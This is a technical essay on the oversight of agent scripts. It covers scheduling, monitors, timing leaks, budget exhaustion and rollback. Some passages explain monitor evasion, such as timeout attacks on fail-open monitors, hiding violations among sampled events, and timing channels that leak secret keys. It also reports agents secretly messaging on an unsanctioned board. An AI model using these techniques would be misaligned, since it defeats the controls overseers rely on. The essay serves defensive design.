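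Which programs finish within the budget has little to do with what they compute. If program 7 stops after 50 steps, and program 8 is a copy that first wastes 2,000 steps, the overseer may get only program 7's result within the budget, even though both programs would give the same answer.

Running selected programs again with a larger step budget can recover some of the outputs missed in a shorter first run. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) needed the outputs of all programs of a fixed length on many inputs, and a small step budget would have omitted the programs that halt late without any warning. A separate scan, which also detected repeated states, identified exactly which programs these were. The software then reran them with the full budget and checked that the number of halts across both runs matched the scan's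 total. This is feasible for short programs on a simple machine, where an overseer can determine whether nearly every program halts, but a scan of ordinary scripts would leave many unresolved.

### Fair scheduling in operating systems

Operating systems also share processors among programs that may never stop. The scheduler interrupts a running process after a few milliseconds and lets another continue, so an endless loop can't stop the others from running. Linux can divide processor time by weight. If two busy control groups compete for the same processors and one has three times the other's weight, it gets about three times as much processor time.

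The operating system deals with a finite number of processes, which can all start at once. It measures turns in time instead of steps, and it skips processes that are waiting for a disk or a network. Two runs of the same programs can therefore interleave them differently. In dovetailing, the order is fixed, which makes an exact formula possible. Switching programs after every instruction would be very slow, so a practical dovetailing scheduler would also use longer slices. The formula still holds if each "step" is a slice of, say, ten milliseconds of execution.

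*Proof Obligations for Specification and Refinement of Liveness Properties under Weak Fairness* (Ruíz Barradas and Bert, 2005) describes fair execution mathematically with an operator called "dovetail". The operator runs two commands in parallel on separate copies of the state, without permanently neglecting either, and accepts the outcome of one that finishes. One example is a command that either sets n to 0 or runs itself again and then adds 1 to n. With an ordinary choice, the program could take the second option every time and never finish. Dovetail prevents this because it eventually runs the first option.

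Fairness in this sense means that every waiting program eventually runs. This is a liveness property, so an hour's wait does not violate it. An overseer with a deadline needs a stronger guarantee, such as a turn for each program within every N time slices. Ruíz Barradas and Bert also require a finite set of events for their fairness assumption, whereas dovetailing can handle an endless list of programs because only n of them run in round n.

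### Searching for a violation and a proof at once

A gatekeeper can check the rule "never delete the user's files" by alternating between two searches. One runs the script in a sandbox that blocks deletions and records any attempt. The other goes through possible proofs that the script never attempts a deletion. The gatekeeper reaches a verdict in at most twice the time that the faster search would need alone.

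Pérez-Acle proved that for a "never do X" rule, violations can be confirmed but compliance cannot. If both could be confirmed, one of the two searches would always succeed. Instead, both may run forever on a harmless script, so the gatekeeper needs a budget and a third verdict, "undecided".

The search for violations may itself need dovetailing. If the rule has to hold for every input, the gatekeeper can't wait for the script to finish on input 1 before trying input 2, because the script may never finish. If it dovetails over the inputs, it will eventually find any input that leads to a deletion, but if the script is harmless, the search will never end.

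Hutter's paper contains an elaborate theoretical example of running a proof search alongside the programs it concerns. His algorithm solves a precisely specified problem with three processes that run at the same time:

1. The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit.
2. The second also gets 10% and calculates these time limits for the input at hand.
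3. The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. It restarts with doubled limits, so that it can switch to a better program when the other two find one.

The total time is at most five times the proven time limit of the best such program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to calculate that limit, plus another constant. This added constant again rules out practical use, because it doubles with every extra bit in the proof and exceeds 10^32 steps for a proof of only 100 bits.

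A gatekeeper for an agent's scripts would need a proof search that concentrates on likely proofs, as termination provers do. Both searches also have to be sound, because the gatekeeper acts on whichever evidence arrives first. If one search sometimes accepts a bad proof, running a reliable search alongside it won't prevent the mistake.

### Several monitors on one agent

Several monitors can also judge the same tool call. In Ferrando's test with two monitors, each caught unsafe requests that the other let through. Dovetailing becomes relevant if a monitor's check can take a very long time or hang, as it might if the monitor analyzes a script before allowing it to start.

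Suppose five monitors share one processor. Four need a second each, and the fifth never finishes. If the oversight layer runs them in sequence and the fifth comes first, the layer gets no verdicts. If the monitors take turns, it gets verdicts from the other four within about five seconds.

The oversight layer can block the call as soon as one monitor objects, but it can allow the call only if every monitor agrees, and the fifth will never finish. Taking turns therefore guarantees that any objection arrives promptly, but the layer could still wait forever to allow a call. It still needs a deadline for each monitor and a rule for how to treat a missing verdict.

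A system that runs several monitors at once shouldn't let the first verdict decide, whether that verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". If it did, an attacker would only have to deceive the fastest monitor, which is probably also the simplest.

### Racing candidate solutions

Agent systems already run several attempts at a task under a shared budget. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a coordinating agent launches workers and later chooses an answer. Each worker is a single language model call on text problems, but on a programming benchmark it is an agent that can run many commands and make many model calls. The system reports the remaining budget each time the workers use another tenth of the total, and instructs the coordinator to finish after they have used nine tenths.

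*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a search that divides a budget among separate runs. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed small programs, and a simulation scored them. The run lengths followed the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, described earlier for restarting a single task. In a simulated comparison, this schedule stayed within 1.3 points of the best possible division on average, at every budget up to 160 rounds of proposals. It overtook fixed runs of 5 rounds at a budget of about 10 rounds, and fixed runs of 30 rounds at a budget of about 50.

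In Jain and Vedam's tests with software repairs, the same sequence did much worse than a single uninterrupted attempt. One likely reason for the difference is that even a short run in the search for programs could produce one with a good score. One run's first program scored 50 points. But a repair that needs more than 16 model calls produces nothing useful if the overseer stops it after eight.

When candidates have scores, the overseer can also drop the weak ones early. Suppose it runs 16 candidate programs for 10 seconds each. It then runs the best eight for another 20 seconds each, the best four for another 40, and the best two for another 80. Each stage takes 160 seconds of processor time, so the total is 640 seconds, and the two finalists have run for 150 seconds each. Running all 16 for that long would take 2,400 seconds.

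Dropping candidates gives up dovetailing's guarantee that every program that halts will eventually finish. A program that spends its first 10 seconds preparing a table may look like the weakest and turn out to be the best. The overseer can keep the guarantee by giving weak candidates less processor time without stopping them. A candidate that always keeps at least 1% of the processor and needs 60 seconds of processor time will finish within 100 minutes, if the overseer can wait that long.

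Neither approach helps much to rank the five number searches. Each search produces no output until it succeeds, so the overseer has no scores to compare. The overseer could only use an estimate made in advance, such as the agent's confidence in each method.

Whatever the schedule, a candidate that finishes may give a wrong result, so each result needs to be verified. Hutter's time bounds for Levin's search include the time this takes. If verification takes an hour, running and checking a one-second candidate takes more than an hour. Verification needs its own time limit, or a result that makes the checker hang would stop the search.

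### Keeping the programs apart

The formula for step t of program i requires only that the scheduler can pause and resume each program. Three further assumptions must hold for the combined run to give the same results as separate runs.

**The programs have separate state.** If two of the number searches save their progress to the same file, they will overwrite each other's data. If the scheduler drops a search that has locked the file, the others may wait forever for the lock. The scheduler in *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* can give programs a shared memory, which helps if they are meant to build on each other's results, but then their runs are no longer independent.

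**The candidates should have no effects outside the sandbox.** The scheduler can discard a losing candidate's state but can't unsend an email. If five candidates for booking a hotel each make a real reservation, the user has five reservations. Restarting with doubled limits makes this worse, since one candidate may send the same request on every pass. An overseer can let the candidates prepare their actions in isolation and carry out only the winner's, unless a candidate needs a real reply before it can continue.

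**The candidates don't communicate.** If one candidate can read another's answer, five matching answers may come from a single mistake. A candidate that can send messages could persuade the others to stop, or pass them a method for deceiving the verifier. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report that the research organization METR published in August.

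Separate containers satisfy the first assumption fairly well but don't automatically satisfy the other two. Sandboxes can pass messages through a package server or cache that they can all write to, even if each sandbox blocks direct connections to the others. The overseer has to make such services read-only or give each sandbox its own copy.

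## What can be learned by comparing two runs of the same program?

Running programs side by side also helps check that the output doesn't depend on a secret, which no monitor can judge from a single run. Suppose a script reads a customer file, runs the number search and uploads the number 28 to an outside server. The upload alone doesn't show whether the number depends on the file. The script might upload 28 whatever the file contains, or 28 might be the number of customers.

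Running the script again with a different customer file can show whether the customer data affects the output. If the new file lists 31 customers, everything else is the same, and the script uploads 31, then the data affected the output. If the script uploads 28 again, that is weaker evidence that the data has no effect, because a third file might still change the result.

This requirement is called noninterference. *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) defines it by dividing inputs and outputs into public and secret ones. A program obeys the rule if any two inputs with the same public part always lead to the same public output. Showing a violation therefore takes two runs, neither of which breaks any rule by itself. Other rules need more runs to show a violation. If a program can output the k shares of a divided secret,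 it may take k runs to show that together they reveal all the shares.

### When one copy is only slower

Ngo and colleagues assume that a program responds to every input in finite time, so an overseer can always wait for the next output and compare it. But an agent's script may never respond. Suppose an overseer runs two copies with different secrets, and the first publishes a 0 and exits before the second has published anything. The second may publish the same 0 a moment later, or it may never publish anything, which would be a leak. Pérez-Acle proves that, for this reason, an overseer cannot confirm that a program never leaks, and can confirm only some leaks, such as those in which the copies publish different values at the same position.

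His version of the rule compares the complete lists of published values and ignores their timing. A budget cuts both lists short, which can make equal lists look different. Suppose both copies publish an endless series of zeros, one copy every two steps and the other every three. After 60 steps, one has published 30 zeros and the other 20. The lists differ in length at every step from the fourth on, so a test that requires equal lists will reject this program under any budget of four or more steps, even though the program obeys the rule.

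Pérez-Acle measured this error on his 2.2 million random programs by running each one with the secret set to 0 and then to 1. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected from 0.03% of the shortest compliant programs to 0.37% of the longest. Longer tests did no better, rejecting 5,433 compliant programs after 1,024 steps and 5,434 after 4,096. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. The test made no errors on the 305,340 compliant programs whose two runs both halted within the limit.

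These rates might be higher for real scripts, because these often print a status line every few seconds until someone stops them.

An overseer can avoid these wrong rejections by comparing only the positions that both copies have reached. A mismatch proves a leak. If both copies have stopped with equal lists, the output is the same for these two secrets. In all other cases the verdict is "undecided", even if the program leaks by ceasing to produce output. This may leave many programs undecided. When Pérez-Acle tested all short programs, his error-free methods settled the secrecy rule for only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could determine, far fewer than for the rule against a forbidden action.

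### One copy for each secrecy level

An overseer can also enforce the rule without judging the program at all. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, run one copy of the program for each secrecy level and control what each copy receives and sends. With two levels, the rules are:

| The program | Public copy | Secret copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a public input | Receives it | Receives the value that the public copy read, after waiting for it if necessary |
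| Reads a secret input | Receives a fixed default value | Receives the real value |
| Makes a public output | The output goes out | The system discards the output |
| Makes a secret output | The system discards the output | The output goes out |

In the example, the public copy receives an empty customer file and makes the upload. The secret copy receives the real file and can write a report to the user's private folder. If the script uploads the result of the number search, the server receives 28 as usual. If it uploads the number of customers, the server receives 0. The upload can't depend on the real file because the public copy never has access to it.

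The secret copy reuses the public copy's inputs so that, for example, a program that asks the user for confirmation doesn't ask twice. But if a script reads a public input only when the secret has a certain value, the secret copy may wait forever for an input that the public copy never reads.

Devriese and Piessens prove, for a simple deterministic language, that a program produces its usual outputs whenever its normal run ends, provided it already obeys the rule and the secret doesn't affect whether it stops. Monitors and pre-run checks can't protect the secret in every program without sometimes interfering with a harmless one. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), all techniques known at the time that could protect the secret in every program without this interference ran several copies of the program.

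Comparing two runs of a program can show where they first differ, but later comparisons mean little because the two processes may be doing different things. Devriese and Piessens describe an earlier Linux system, TightLip, that gives a second process a version of the confidential file with the secrets removed and checks whether both processes make the same requests to the operating system. After the first difference, TightLip has to treat all later output as sensitive, and it may block the request, kill the process or continue with the second process instead.

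Running the extra copies takes more time or memory. On a dual-core computer with two secrecy levels, Devriese and Piessens found that running the copies one after the other at least doubled the running time of most test programs but used little extra memory. Running them in parallel took 2–25% longer than a normal run on most programs and used 50–100% more memory. One program that spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs finished sooner, because each copy only had to wait for those at its own level.

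### When one copy never stops

The proof that secure multi-execution protects the secret assumes that the public copy always has priority. Suppose a script writes a private report and then enters an endless loop. The system discards the public copy's report, and that copy loops forever. The secret copy never starts, so the user never gets the report, even though the script hasn't leaked anything. An overseer could solve this by stopping the public copy after a fixed number of steps. This wouldn't leak anything, because neither the limit nor the public copy depends on the secret.

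Interleaving the copies, as in dovetailing, would also let the secret copy run, but it can reveal something about the secret. Say the public copy needs 30 seconds of processor time before it makes an upload, and the two copies take equal turns on one processor. The upload goes out after about 30 seconds if the secret copy stops immediately, but after about 60 if the secret copy keeps running. An observer who sees only the upload can tell from its timing which of these happened.

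Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf examine several schedules in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* (2011). One prevents this leak by leaving the processor idle during the secret copy's turns after that copy has stopped. The upload then always goes out after 60 seconds, even if the processor has been idle half the time.

The copies can still affect each other through the hardware. The secret copy may push the public copy's data out of the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) and so slow the public copy down. It may also crash the public copy by using up nearly all the main memory. The only way to prevent this is to finish running the public copy before starting the secret one.

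| Schedule | If the public copy never stops | How the secret can affect the public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the public copy first | The secret copy never runs | It can't |
| Run the secret copy only while the public copy waits | The secret copy may never run | Through the cache and memory |
| Take turns among copies that can still run | The secret copy keeps running | Through the number of turns, the cache and memory |
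| Take fixed turns, with idle time for stopped copies | The secret copy keeps running | Through the cache and memory |

With more levels, the order in which the copies run matters even when every copy stops. If the Army and the Navy may not see each other's secrets, and the Army's copy runs first, the Navy's copy can calculate from its starting time how long the Army's took. This contradicts the 2010 theorem that running the copies in order gives protection between all levels. Kashyap and colleagues propose running the unclassified copy to its end, then giving the Army's and Navy's copies fixed alternating turns. This protects lower levels completely from higher ones, and the Army and Navy from each other except for leaks through the hardware. But a lower-level copy that never stops can still keep the higher ones from running.

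### How much a stop reveals

If an overseer runs only one copy of a program, and that copy has access to the secret, the program can leak the secret by stopping or going silent at a particular point. Suppose a script counts upward from 0, publishes each number, and enters a silent endless loop when it reaches the user's four-digit PIN. An observer who waits long enough can read the PIN from the last number. Some definitions of noninterference compare only runs that end, so this script would satisfy them because it never ends.

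According to Kashyap and colleagues, the time this kind of leak takes grows exponentially with the number of bits in the secret, so a budget limits the leak. If the script can publish only the numbers from 0 to 999, the observer learns the PIN only if it is below 1,000.

Leaks through timing are faster. With a limit of 60 seconds, and finish times visible to the second, a run has 61 possible outcomes because it can finish in any of the 60 seconds or time out. Even if the output is always the same, the outcome can reveal up to about 5.9 bits (log₂ 61). A script designed to leak a 128-bit encryption key could do so in 22 runs.

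The overseer can reduce the leak by releasing results only at fixed times. If it releases them every 15 seconds, a result that is ready after 10 seconds goes out after 15, and there are only five possible outcomes.

| What an observer can see | Possible outcomes | Most that one run can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Finish time to the millisecond | 60,001 | 15.9 bits |
| Finish time to the second | 61 | 5.9 bits |
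| Release every 15 seconds, or a timeout | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Release only at 60 seconds, or a timeout | 2 | 1 bit |
| The same message at 60 seconds in every case | 1 | 0 bits |

Releasing results only at set times slows the agent down. An agent that makes 100 calls of 10 seconds each, one after another, normally needs about 17 minutes. With a release every 15 seconds it needs 25 minutes, and with releases only at the deadline it needs an hour and 40 minutes. Even with releases only at the deadline, the 100 calls could reveal up to 100 bits about the secret, because each one shows whether the script finished in time. To prevent this, the overseer has to hide timeouts from the observer, so an agent that isn't allowed to learn the secret couldn't find out whether its own script had finished.

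The overseer can use the processor for other work while holding back a result. But another program on the same machine might then detect that it is running faster, as the public copy did when the secret copy stopped.

### Comparing runs of AI agents

Several papers from 2026 use the comparison of two runs to define or test security for AI agents, not as a way to run the agent. Two runs can differ by chance because a language model may answer differently each time, so the definitions compare the probabilities of the possible outputs.

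*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents and proves a guarantee of this kind for every program written in it, including agents that write and run code. The guarantee is termination-insensitive, so it doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a run ends. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system that protects groups of agents against instructions planted in data. That system wouldn't meet the same guarantee, because untrusted data can still influence which branch of a plan the agents follow, which can change their visible output. The paper also warns that the usual methods of finding and narrowing hidden channels may not be enough for agents that behave strategically.

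*PACE* (2026), a defense that checks an agent's tool calls, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison but doesn't claim to achieve it, because it can't try every context in which an agent might use a tool. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the idea to untrusted data instead of secrets. It keeps the user's instructions the same, changes only the untrusted text the agent reads, and tests whether a protected response or action changes.

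Secure multi-execution would probably be easier to apply to an agent's scripts than to the agent itself. Running the whole agent twice would roughly double its model calls. Devriese and Piessens see no fundamental obstacle to using the method on programs that involve chance, but they leave the proof open. Running a second copy of a short script takes little computation, but the method protects only secrets that the script reads while it runs. If the agent has already read the customer file when it writes the script, it may copy customer data into the script's text, and the public copy could upload it.

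## What should happen when the budget runs out?

So far, the oversight layer has mostly killed any program that reached its limit. That is usually fine for the number search, which changes almost nothing outside its own memory. Killing other programs can leave work half-finished or waste hours of computation. The oversight layer has several other options.

| Response | What it preserves | What it costs | What it needs from the sandbox |
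|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | Files and output the program has already written | Everything in the program's memory | A way to kill all its processes |
| Freeze | Everything, for as long as the machine stays on | Memory, and any locks the program holds | A way to pause all its processes |
| Save the state and request more budget | Everything up to the moment of saving | Disk space, time to save, and a wait for the decision | Matching copies of files and memory |
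| Return partial results | The finished part of the work | The rest of the work, and the risk that someone takes the part for the whole | A program that writes results as it goes |
| Undo | The state before the run | All the work of the run | A snapshot or transaction that began before the run |

How much work is lost when a script is killed depends on how it saves its progress. If the number search keeps its current candidate only in memory, killing it after an hour loses an hour of work. If it writes the candidate to a file once a minute, killing it loses at most a minute of work, and the next run can continue from the saved candidate. The file also gives the user a partial result, such as "no match up to 4,812,000".

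Freezing works well for short interruptions, as in AgentCgroup. But if a frozen program has locked a database table, every other program that needs the table has to wait. Its network connections may also time out. If a person won't decide about a larger budget until the next morning, it is better to save the program's state to disk.

Saving and undoing take time, so the overseer has to start them before the budget runs out. With a 60-second limit, it could tell the script at 55 seconds to finish up, then kill it at 60.

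### Saving a run so that it can continue

To resume a program later, the sandbox must save its memory and files as they were at the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves text in the program's memory that is no longer on disk, while restoring only the memory makes the program continue with files that have since changed. To save both, *Planarian* (2026) combines an existing tool that saves running processes with an existing file system that can take snapshots.

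*TenonAgent* (2026) avoids having to save a sandbox's memory by releasing the sandbox only between actions, when none of the agent's processes is running. Software outside the sandbox must keep the agent's conversation and progress, and each action must start a new process and store anything later actions need in designated folders. If the agent has started a background server, the sandbox stays in memory. The method can save the agent that started a script, but it can't save the script itself partway through.

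Restoring a saved state can also restore spent budget and permissions that are no longer valid. If the state includes the budget counter, the program gets back what it has spent since the save, which breaks the argument that every run must end. When *Agent libOS* (2026) starts a copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it reserves the copy's budget from the current parent's budget. It also removes any expired or revoked permissions.

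A restored agent may also repeat actions it has already completed. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes some systems that record the result of each action and return that result if the agent repeats the action. The record has to be kept outside the saved state, or the restore would erase it.

### A database change and a payment

Suppose a script is meant to update 1,000 supplier records in a company's database and pay one supplier 500 euros. When its time runs out, it has updated 600 records and sent the payment request to the bank, but the bank has not replied.

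If the script made its updates in a single transaction, the database can restore the old values until the script commits the transaction. Killing the script before then breaks its connection to the database, which discards the 600 updates.

If the script completed each update separately, a snapshot from before the run can restore the old values, as long as the database is inside the sandbox and nobody else uses it. Restoring a shared database would also erase changes other people have made since the snapshot. In that case, the overseer needs an inverse operation that restores only the 600 old values.

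*CoAgent* (2026) points out that a change often destroys the information needed to reverse it. Each of its tools therefore has one part that saves this information, a second that then makes the change, and a third that can reverse it. For example, a tool saves a copy of a database's structure and contents before deleting the database.

None of this works for the payment, because the bank's records are on the bank's computers. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the agent's software can't restore the earlier state on its own. A refund needs the cooperation of the bank or supplier and may involve a fee. If the supplier has already used the money to order materials, the refund doesn't cancel that order.

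Restoring a snapshot could even lead the script to send the payment request a second time.

The overseer also doesn't know whether the payment went through. The time limit may have expired before the request reached the bank, while the bank was processing it, or after the money had left the account. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists four ways to proceed after such a call, each with its own risk. For the payment, they are:

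| The overseer's choice | If the payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | The supplier receives 1,000 euros | No harm |
| Record the payment as made | No harm | The supplier never receives the money |
| Request a refund | The money comes back, perhaps minus a fee | The company claims money it never paid |
| Abandon the task | The company has no record of the payment | No harm |

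The overseer can wait instead, but then the task stays unfinished. Resolving this requires help from the bank. The bank can let the overseer check whether the payment went through. Or it can accept a unique number with each request and return the original outcome when the same number arrives again, which makes it safe to resend the request. The overseer has to store this number outside the sandbox.

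A benchmark that checks only the final answer may pass an agent that repeated a completed action and fail one that stopped safely, according to *UndoBench* (2026).

It would have been easier to hold the payment back until the database update had succeeded. When the time ran out, the overseer could have discarded the payment request along with the 600 updates.

### Sandboxes that can undo an agent's work

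Several recent systems for agents work this way. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) carries out reversible actions immediately and holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, until the whole group of actions has succeeded. If an agent is booking a trip, for example, Atomix makes the reservations at once but holds the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

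In one test, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of 500 invalid ones. With no errors in 500 trials, the true rate of invalid releases could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The protection also depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's description mark it as destructive but has no direct way to state how its effects can be reversed, at what cost, or for how long.

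In another test, each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Mohammadi and colleagues counted a task as a success only if it left no duplicate or unfinished effects. Atomix succeeded at 17 of 30 tasks. A simpler method, which restores a checkpoint and replays the run, succeeded at 16, and no other method succeeded at more than two. The simpler method therefore recovered from failed calls about as well as Atomix did. Atomix's main advantage over it is that it holds back irreversible actions.

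*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's whole task. Local changes go into a temporary copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Before releasing a message, Cordon traces how earlier results led to it. It can therefore stop a chat message that summarizes a log file containing a password, even if the message doesn't include the password. In tests on workflows that each involved a violation, Cordon stopped all 45 violations in time, while methods based on existing defenses stopped 14. Rolling back local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly in all 15 checks.

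A much simpler method is to copy the project folder before each risky command and restore the copy if the command fails. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested this on a 250 MB folder, and it recovered from all 20 deliberate failures. Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, a 39% increase, though Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%. The system restores the folder only if the command reports an error, so if a command deletes the wrong files without an error and isn't on the system's list of forbidden commands, the files stay deleted.

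Copying everything is wasteful because little changes from one step to the next. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, each step changed an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their sandbox, DeltaBox, saves only the changes. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds but doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the agent is waiting for its language model. Restoring takes about 2 milliseconds if a copy of the process is ready in memory and about 9 if not. On the same tasks, the existing sandbox E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore.

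These results come from the systems' own developers. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people relying on a recovery feature in agent software. The run fully recovered in 19 cases, partly recovered in 54, and failed to recover in 45, while 10 cases were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint led to a full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. In one report, a user who undid an agent's bad edit also lost their own unsaved changes to the project.

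These numbers don't show how often recovery fails, because most of the reports are GitHub complaints, which people seldom file when everything works. But none of the 38 systems in everyday use that Hapuarachchi examined offered a way to reverse an agent's effects on outside services.

Logs were the only type of feature with no failures. In 7 of 25 reports, they led to a full recovery because they showed the operator what had happened. An overseer that undoes a run should therefore keep the run's log.

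### When the monitor runs out of time

A monitor that has to approve each action in advance has its own deadline. If it hasn't reached a verdict by then, the oversight layer must either block the action ("fail-closed") or allow it ("fail-open"), in which case a later verdict can't prevent it.

Suppose a monitor misses its deadline on 2% of calls, and an agent makes 100 calls. If the system allows calls when the monitor times out, an average of two take effect unchecked; if it blocks them, the agent loses the same number. Most of the blocked calls are probably harmless, but an agent that needs every call and can't retry would finish only about 13% of the time (0.98^100).

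An attacker can exploit either default with a script that takes so long to analyze that the monitor misses its deadline. If the monitor fails open, the attacker can choose which script runs unchecked. If it fails closed, the attacker's script doesn't run, but many such scripts could keep the monitor from approving other work.

Blocking is the safe default for a rule of the form "never do X", because a run that has obeyed the rule so far still obeys it if the next action is blocked. This is why Ferrando requires a gate to block the action whenever the gate fails.

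But blocking an action can cause harm if the action was needed to prevent damage. Suppose an agent has opened a firewall port for maintenance and now tries to close it. If the monitor misses its deadline and the oversight layer blocks the action, the network stays exposed. Similarly, if a machine overheats and the agent must open a cooling valve within ten seconds, blocking the action violates that requirement.

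Operators should therefore choose the default for each type of action. They could block payments, deletions and uploads, but allow a short list of protective actions, such as closing a port. Every action on the list must be acceptable without a check, because an attacker may try to trigger it. Letting an agent shut down a server might be a mistake if the server hosts a hospital's records.

A monitor with too little time for an exact answer can sometimes calculate a cautious one instead. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that an action would break a rule. The exact calculation can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, so they replace it with a faster one that never underestimates the risk. If the estimate is within the risk limit, the true risk is too. Because the estimate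 can be too high, the monitor blocks some harmless actions.

Suppose the limit is 50%, and an agent makes a call that would send two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45% probability that the first contains confidential information and a 25% probability that the second does. Each is below the limit, but the probability that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and up to 70% if they aren't. A monitor that checks each message separately would allow the call, whereas one that uses the combined risk would block it.

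Simple monitors add little delay. In Ferrando's measurements, a tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. But these monitors returned a verdict immediately, so the figures cover only the surrounding software. If a language model takes two seconds to check each call, 100 calls take over three minutes longer, and the model's tokens cost money.

Waiting for a person can take much longer. Tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, but Chen and colleagues excluded the wait for human approval from this comparison.

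### Watching only some of the events

If checking every event would slow the program down too much, the monitor can check a sample. Suppose each check takes 2 milliseconds, and the operator allows the monitor 5% of the running time. It can then make 25 checks a second. If the program produces 1,000 events a second, the monitor checks 2.5% of them.

If a single event can break the rule, as when a script writes outside its folder, any violation in the sample proves that the rule was broken. A sample without violations is much weaker evidence that the rule was followed. If the monitor checks each event with probability p, it catches at least one of k violations with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

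At a 2.5% sampling rate, the monitor has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 100 violations, but only a 2.5% chance of catching a violation that happens only once. Sampling is therefore good at finding frequent faults but nearly useless against a single disastrous upload.

A random sample can also be used to estimate an upper limit on how common violations are. If 300 randomly chosen events contain none, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all events are violations. For a program with 100,000 events, that could still mean about 1,000 violations.

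Missing events cause more trouble when a rule connects several events. If the rule is "send nothing after reading a file", a monitor that misses the reading will also miss the violation. Missed events can also cause false alarms. If a monitor enforcing "send a report only after approval" misses the approval, it will flag a permitted report, so an apparent violation doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule.

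Ferrando proves that a monitor can always give the right answer only if any two runs that look the same to it also have the same right answer. He tested this with eight requests to send a report about a computer incident, six of them unsafe. A monitor with all the relevant information made no mistakes. Without information about which incident each approval was for, it let one unsafe report through. When it received no approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

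Skipping events also distorts rules that count them. If an approval is meant to expire after six steps but the monitor receives only every second step, the approval lasts for twelve steps.

Sampling can't prevent violations among the events it skips, because they take effect unchecked. It is sensible to check every irreversible action, along with the events that the rules for those actions depend on, and sample the rest. If the monitor has to check a smaller share of events when the program is busy, an attacker could hide a violation in a burst of harmless events. Sampling the riskier kinds of event at a fixed rate prevents this, but the monitor's workload then rises with the number of events.

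### What to tell the agent after a stop

An agent that receives only an error may try the same thing again. Yan observed that small language models sometimes kept retrying a command that the sandbox had refused. He suggests telling the agent in its instructions that it works in a sandbox, so that it changes its plan after a refusal. The monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe returns an explanation with each blocked call so that the agent can try another way.

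Agents also repeat commands on their own. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 28 of 33 tasks with one model and 108 of 111 with another. The longest series had 56 repetitions. Some repetition is normal in programming, but repeating a command that has timed out usually wastes budget unless something has changed.

For the number search, a useful message would state that the script reached its sixty-second limit after testing every number up to 4,812,000 without a match, and would give the task's remaining budget.

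After a rollback, the message must also list what the overseer has undone. The agent's conversation still records that it edited a file, but the edit is gone. The same mismatch occurs when a sandbox restores files but not memory. If the overseer doesn't know whether an outside action, such as the payment, took effect, it should say so and tell the agent not to repeat the action.

Telling an agent that the monitor ran out of time is risky, because an agent under an attacker's control then learns how to get past a fail-open monitor.

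### What is lost when an agent ends

Stopping an agent can lose more information than stopping a script. Foster argues that an agent which has run for a long time has accumulated strategies, knowledge of its situation and unfinished plans, and that stopping it may discard them all. He concludes that systems should be able to save this state, move it elsewhere, and weigh the value of continuing against that of stopping.

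For a coding agent, Zheng and colleagues add the slow start of a new container and the risk that the new agent takes a different approach and misses a solution the first one had nearly reached. In their experiments, the agent's software ran in the same container as its tools, so a test run that exhausted the memory could end the agent too. An operator can avoid much of this loss by keeping the conversation outside the sandbox and killing only the tool call that went over its limit.

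Foster's argument gives a good reason to save an agent's state before ending it, but a weaker reason to let the agent continue. Suppose an agent has spent 18 dollars and needs another 5 to finish, while a new agent could finish for 3 using the first agent's notes. The 18 dollars are spent either way, so the operator should start the new agent if both are equally likely to succeed.

Resuming an agent from its saved state is sometimes unsafe. If an agent has started to follow instructions that an attacker planted in an email, its saved conversation still contains the email, so resuming the agent may resume the attack. The operator should then keep the saved state for the investigation and give the task to a new agent that has not read the email.
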